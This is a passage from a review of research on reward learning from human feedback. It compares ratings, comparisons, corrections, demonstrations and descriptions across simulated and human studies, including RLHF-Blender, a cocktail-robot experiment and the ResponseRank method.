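The five proposals specify what to vary but mostly not what researchers should expect to find. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, which Metz and three co-authors revised in February 2025, goes further by surveying 141 papers from 2008 to 2024 and classifying feedback along nine dimensions. Six of these come from RLHF-Blender's encoding. The other three are whether people volunteer feedback or respond to a request, how many options they choose from, and whether their feedback is the only source of information about the reward. The paper also reclassifies corrections as relative feedback, because they improve on a run that the person has seen.

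The framework adds seven qualities of good feedback and ways to measure each. They cover the experience of the person giving feedback, how well the interface can record it, and how much a reward model can learn from it. Improving one quality often worsens another, which leads to testable predictions.

One trade-off is between expressiveness and effort. Metz and colleagues expect people to find instructions and descriptions more expressive than other feedback, especially when the agent is unskilled or the person is an expert. They also expect demonstrations and descriptions to take more effort. A study could have participants teach one agent from early in training and one from late in training, then rate how well they could express themselves and how hard they had to work. If demonstrations felt no more expressive than ratings even with the early agent, the prediction about expressiveness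 would be wrong.

*Asking Smarter Questions* provides some evidence on effort. Its participants rated the physical demand of answering preference queries at 3.8 on average, while a separate group who had guided a robot arm by hand rated the demand of that task at 31.7. Moving a robot arm is physical work, though, so these ratings are weak evidence about the effort of giving demonstrations with a keyboard.

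Metz and colleagues also expect people to be most consistent when they repeat comparisons and rankings, and least consistent when they repeat demonstrations. They expect corrections to vary less than demonstrations because a correction starts from an existing run. Researchers could test this by asking for the same feedback twice, but counting identical answers would favour comparisons. Someone choosing at random between two options will repeat their choice half the time, while someone demonstrating at random will almost never repeat a path. A fair test has to account for the number of options, as the choice formula does.

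Ranking five episodes produces ten pairwise comparisons, so it should give the reward model more information than a single comparison. But Metz and colleagues expect larger sets of options to tire people more and make their answers more variable. Researchers could test this trade-off by increasing the number of episodes in a ranking from two to five and measuring the time taken and the quality of the learned reward. If each added episode improves the reward less per minute, short rankings are the better use of people's time.

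Metz and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not fully cover how feedback changes over time or how a person and an agent adapt to each other. Lindner and El-Assady had wanted models of people to include these dynamic effects.

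## What experiments with simulated feedback and with people have found

RLHF-Blender's developers made their first broad comparison of feedback types without human teachers. For *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, András Geiszl, Baur and El-Assady wrote a program that generates six kinds of feedback, trained a reward model on each kind and then trained agents on those reward models. They simulated the feedback to cover larger environments and to let other groups reproduce the results.

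### Six kinds of simulated feedback

The experiment covered ten environments: six MuJoCo robots that learn to move, a robot-arm task from MetaWorld and three driving tasks from Highway-Env. For each one, Metz's team trained agents on the ground-truth reward and kept the best four as experts. They took segments of up to 50 steps from 20 saved stages of the experts' training, so the data included clumsy and skilled behaviour. They made five datasets per environment, with 10,000 segments each, in case one sample was unusual.

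Five of the six kinds match those in RLHF-Blender. The sixth, descriptive preference, compares two groups of similar situations.

| Kind of feedback | How the program produced it | How the reward model learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divided the range of returns into ten equal intervals and scored each segment from 1 to 10 | Squared error |
| Comparison | Preferred the segment with the higher return and skipped near-ties | Bradley-Terry penalty |
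| Correction | Restarted from the segment's first state, let the experts act and kept the best result if it beat the original | Bradley-Terry penalty, with the correction preferred to the original |
| Demonstration | Used the same expert runs without the originals | Bradley-Terry penalty, with the demonstration preferred to random behaviour |
| Description | Sorted similar state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters and gave each its average ground-truth reward | Squared error |
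| Descriptive preference | Preferred the cluster with the higher average reward | Bradley-Terry penalty |

The assumption here is only that a demonstration is better than random behaviour, which is safer than giving it the highest possible reward, as the 2023 proposal did.

At first the simulated teachers made no mistakes. The team then added random noise to the rewards behind their answers. Suppose returns range from 0 to 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A teacher comparing segments worth 50 and 55 picks the worse one about 36% of the time, but with segments worth 50 and 80 this falls to about 2%. (The paper calls the noise level β, but a higher value there means a less reliable teacher, the opposite of the rationality coefficient.)

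The program added noise to the recorded states and actions in demonstrations without running the episodes again. A wrong turn therefore never took the agent to a different part of the environment, although a human demonstrator's wrong turn would. The team acknowledges that this method is simplistic.

### Which kinds trained good agents

Some kinds of error-free feedback produced agents as good as the experts in three environments. In other environments, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents trained on feedback did much worse than those trained on the ground-truth reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations worked best in Swimmer.

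The paper plots these agents' scores as curves and tabulates only the scores of agents trained on the ground-truth reward. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, five such agents that differed only in their random seed scored between 4,908 and 5,550. In Walker2d, another two-legged robot, the range was 3,098 to 5,860. The team generally used five runs for each kind of feedback, so a moderate gap between two kinds in Walker2d could easily be due to chance.

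Reward models that agreed closely with the ground truth didn't reliably produce good agents. In Ant, agreement was high but the agents did poorly. In Humanoid, agents came close to expert level despite lower agreement, particularly with demonstrations. Agents can do well despite lower agreement because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In the key-fetching grid world, a small penalty for every step without the key is very different from a single reward for picking it up, but both lead the agent to the key.

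The opposite result in Ant may have arisen because the team measured agreement on recordings from the experts' training, and a new agent can reach states that those recordings don't cover. The reward model has to extrapolate in those states, and the agent learns to reach any that the model overrates. This matters for the studies proposed for RLHF-Blender, several of which would judge feedback against a ground-truth reward. They could show how accurate people's answers are, but they would also have to train agents to find out how useful the answers are.

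Noise also affected descriptions least, while ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the ground truth. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly those trained on corrections. The team suspects that the noise stops the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs of nearly equal quality.

When the team repeated the training with smaller samples of the feedback data, comparisons remained relatively effective, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably less effective. They caution that the test may be unfair to those two types, because they calculated the rating scale and the clusters from the full dataset before discarding most of it.

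### Combining the six reward models

The team also trained agents on all six reward models at once. The simple version rescales the six predictions and averages them. A second version gives a model less weight when its sub-models' predictions are more spread out. For example, if one model predicts a reward of 1 with a spread of 0.1 and another predicts 0 with a spread of 0.4, the simple average is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.8.

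In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind and clearly beat the average of the six. In Walker2d, it did no better than that average and sometimes did worse. A smaller preliminary experiment in HalfCheetah suggests that it helps to choose which kinds to combine. Every pair that left out corrections, the weakest kind in that experiment, did better than either of its kinds alone, while adding corrections made the results worse.

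These experiments don't test the main argument for combining kinds of feedback, which is that one kind can expose the biases of another. All six kinds came from the same ground-truth reward, either directly or through experts trained on it, and the added errors were random. The simulated ratings never grew harsher as the agent improved, so there was no drift for the comparisons to correct. Combining feedback could therefore help more with people than it did here, or less if people make the same mistake whichever kind of feedback they give.

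### Why the ranking may not hold for people

The simulated descriptions contained information that no person could supply. Each dataset had up to 500,000 steps, so a cluster covered about 50 on average, and the program gave each cluster its exact mean reward. A person would have to assign a precise number to an average of many robot postures and movements, then repeat this for thousands of other clusters. The simulated ratings were much less informative because each was a single whole number for up to 50 steps, and the reward model had to infer which steps had earned it. Descriptions may have performed better simply because they contained more information about the ground-truth reward.

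Giving these descriptions is also a different task from marking part of an image with RLHF-Blender's brush, so the simulation provides little evidence of how well marking would work. Metz's team acknowledges that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice, but points to earlier work on interfaces that group similar states.

Giving every kind of feedback 10,000 items does not equalise the human effort either, because a demonstration takes longer than a rating. At ten seconds an answer, 10,000 answers would take almost 28 hours. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a figure of over 700 comparisons for a simple behaviour such as walking forward, and consider even that laborious. For amounts of feedback like this, the test with scarce feedback is more relevant, and it favoured comparisons.

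*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* concludes that its results challenge the presumed superiority of comparisons. This conclusion holds for simulated teachers, for which every question is equally easy. But comparisons are usually favored because people find them easier than scoring, and simulated teachers can't test this. The paper also notes that its simulated noise may underestimate human error, since people misclick and misunderstand instructions, and it calls for studies with people to set more realistic noise levels.

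### How people use ratings and corrections

Human errors can look quite different from random noise. There are several examples in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (2020), a robot study that Metz and colleagues cited in 2023. Koert, Kircher and colleagues asked 20 people, 11 of whom had never interacted with a robot before, to help a robot finish a cocktail by adding lemon juice and sugar but not chocolate.

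The robot showed each planned action on a touchscreen. In one mode, participants could reject the action or suggest a different one. In the other, they could reject it beforehand or rate it as good or bad afterwards. Each participant used both modes, in random order, for ten episodes each.

The robot needed a median of 111 episodes to reach 80% of the maximum reward without human input, 5 with suggestions, and 5.5 with ratings. The medians for human feedback exclude one participant for suggestions and two for ratings, whose robots never reached that level. Nine people taught the robot faster with suggestions and two taught it faster with ratings, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.188). The robot also received a built-in reward for completing the drink, so the study shows that feedback can speed up learning, but not that the robot could have learned the task from feedback alone.

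In the rating mode, most participants steered the robot by using the reject button on every action except the one they wanted, then rating that one as good. One participant rated even correct actions as bad if the robot's first proposal had been wrong, which disrupted the robot's learning. Others gave correct actions bad ratings because they disliked how the robot had gripped an object. These errors are systematic, so more data would not average them out.

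In a second task, the robot had to sort objects by weight. Koert and colleagues did not tell participants this, expecting that some would sort by colour at first. After an initial phase, the robot relied more on what it had learned and began to question the participants' advice. This let it make progress even when some of the advice was wrong, but some participants rejected its suggestions, particularly if they didn't understand the reasons for them. These rejections give some support to RLHF-Blender's proposed study of explanations. Koert and colleagues consider their sample large enough only to indicate trends.

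People also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated recorded segments, and some assigned only one segment to certain rating classes. The simulated ratings from Metz's team used one fixed set of intervals for each dataset, so the rating standard did not vary between raters or over time. The 2026 paper found that its method for learning from ratings, R4, could handle the variation between participants. It also warns that research based only on simulated feedback may produce models that fail when real feedback is inconsistent or biased.

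### Getting more from each comparison

Two 2025 papers present methods meant to make comparisons more efficient rather than replace them. The interface by Kompatscher and colleagues arranges all the sampled behaviours in a circular tree, with similar ones grouped together. The user selects two groups, watches the videos and moves any that are in the wrong group. The user then chooses the better group, so one judgement can produce several preferences.

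Ten reinforcement learning experts recorded 86.7% more preferences this way than with ordinary pairs, and the resulting agents were better in 7 of 10 sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 17% of the time, so the evidence for better agents is weak. The paper also reports a 69.34% increase in the agents' final return across six robotics tasks, but that figure comes from simulated users.

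The extra preferences are also less informative than the same number of separate answers. An earlier tool counted every pair across two groups of videos, so a user who preferred one group of three to another produced nine preferences. A single misplaced video would make three of them unreliable. Kompatscher and colleagues build their training data differently, but any method that draws several preferences from one judgement can still spread errors.

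*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which Metz co-wrote, presents a method for trying to learn how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. The method needs some sign of how strong the preference is, such as how fast the person answered. It ranks comparisons by this sign, but only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those answered by the same person, because some people are generally faster than others. The reward model then learns to predict bigger reward differences between the options in comparisons near the top of the ranking.

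Suppose someone answers one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. A reward model that predicts a reward difference of 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one gives this ranking a probability of 0.49. Swapping the two predictions lowers the probability to 0.22, so training favours the first set of predictions. The ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty is the same in both cases because it uses only which option won.

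With simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data. The team then tried it on real data from 227 crowdworkers who had compared texts for training language models, but response times were not a useful signal there. The team suspects that the workers' additional tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the link between response speed and strength of preference.

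Agreement between workers was more useful. Four people had judged each comparison, and Kaufmann and colleagues treated a preference as stronger when more of them agreed. This raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. The model also reached ordinary training's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons, although measuring agreement requires several people to judge each one. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not significant (p = 0.414).

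The team also trained agents in three MuJoCo environments and one driving task, using simulated differences in return to indicate strength. The agents generally improved, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

### Evidence from RLHF-Blender itself

The framework behind the software has had some outside scrutiny. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that a core group of four developed it and held one open session with six experts. The paper also says that a software implementation and expert interviews validated the framework. The implementation, the BabyAI prototype, shows that one interface can hold several kinds of feedback. The paper has no section on the interviews, so they add little to the evidence on how well people give each kind of feedback.

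The same paper calls for replacing gut feeling with rigorous experiments on different tasks and with people of different backgrounds. In an appendix to the February 2025 version, Metz and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Fitzgerald and colleagues as a rare example of multi-type feedback, and note that it used only simulated teachers. A search found no studies that had used RLHF-Blender with human participants.
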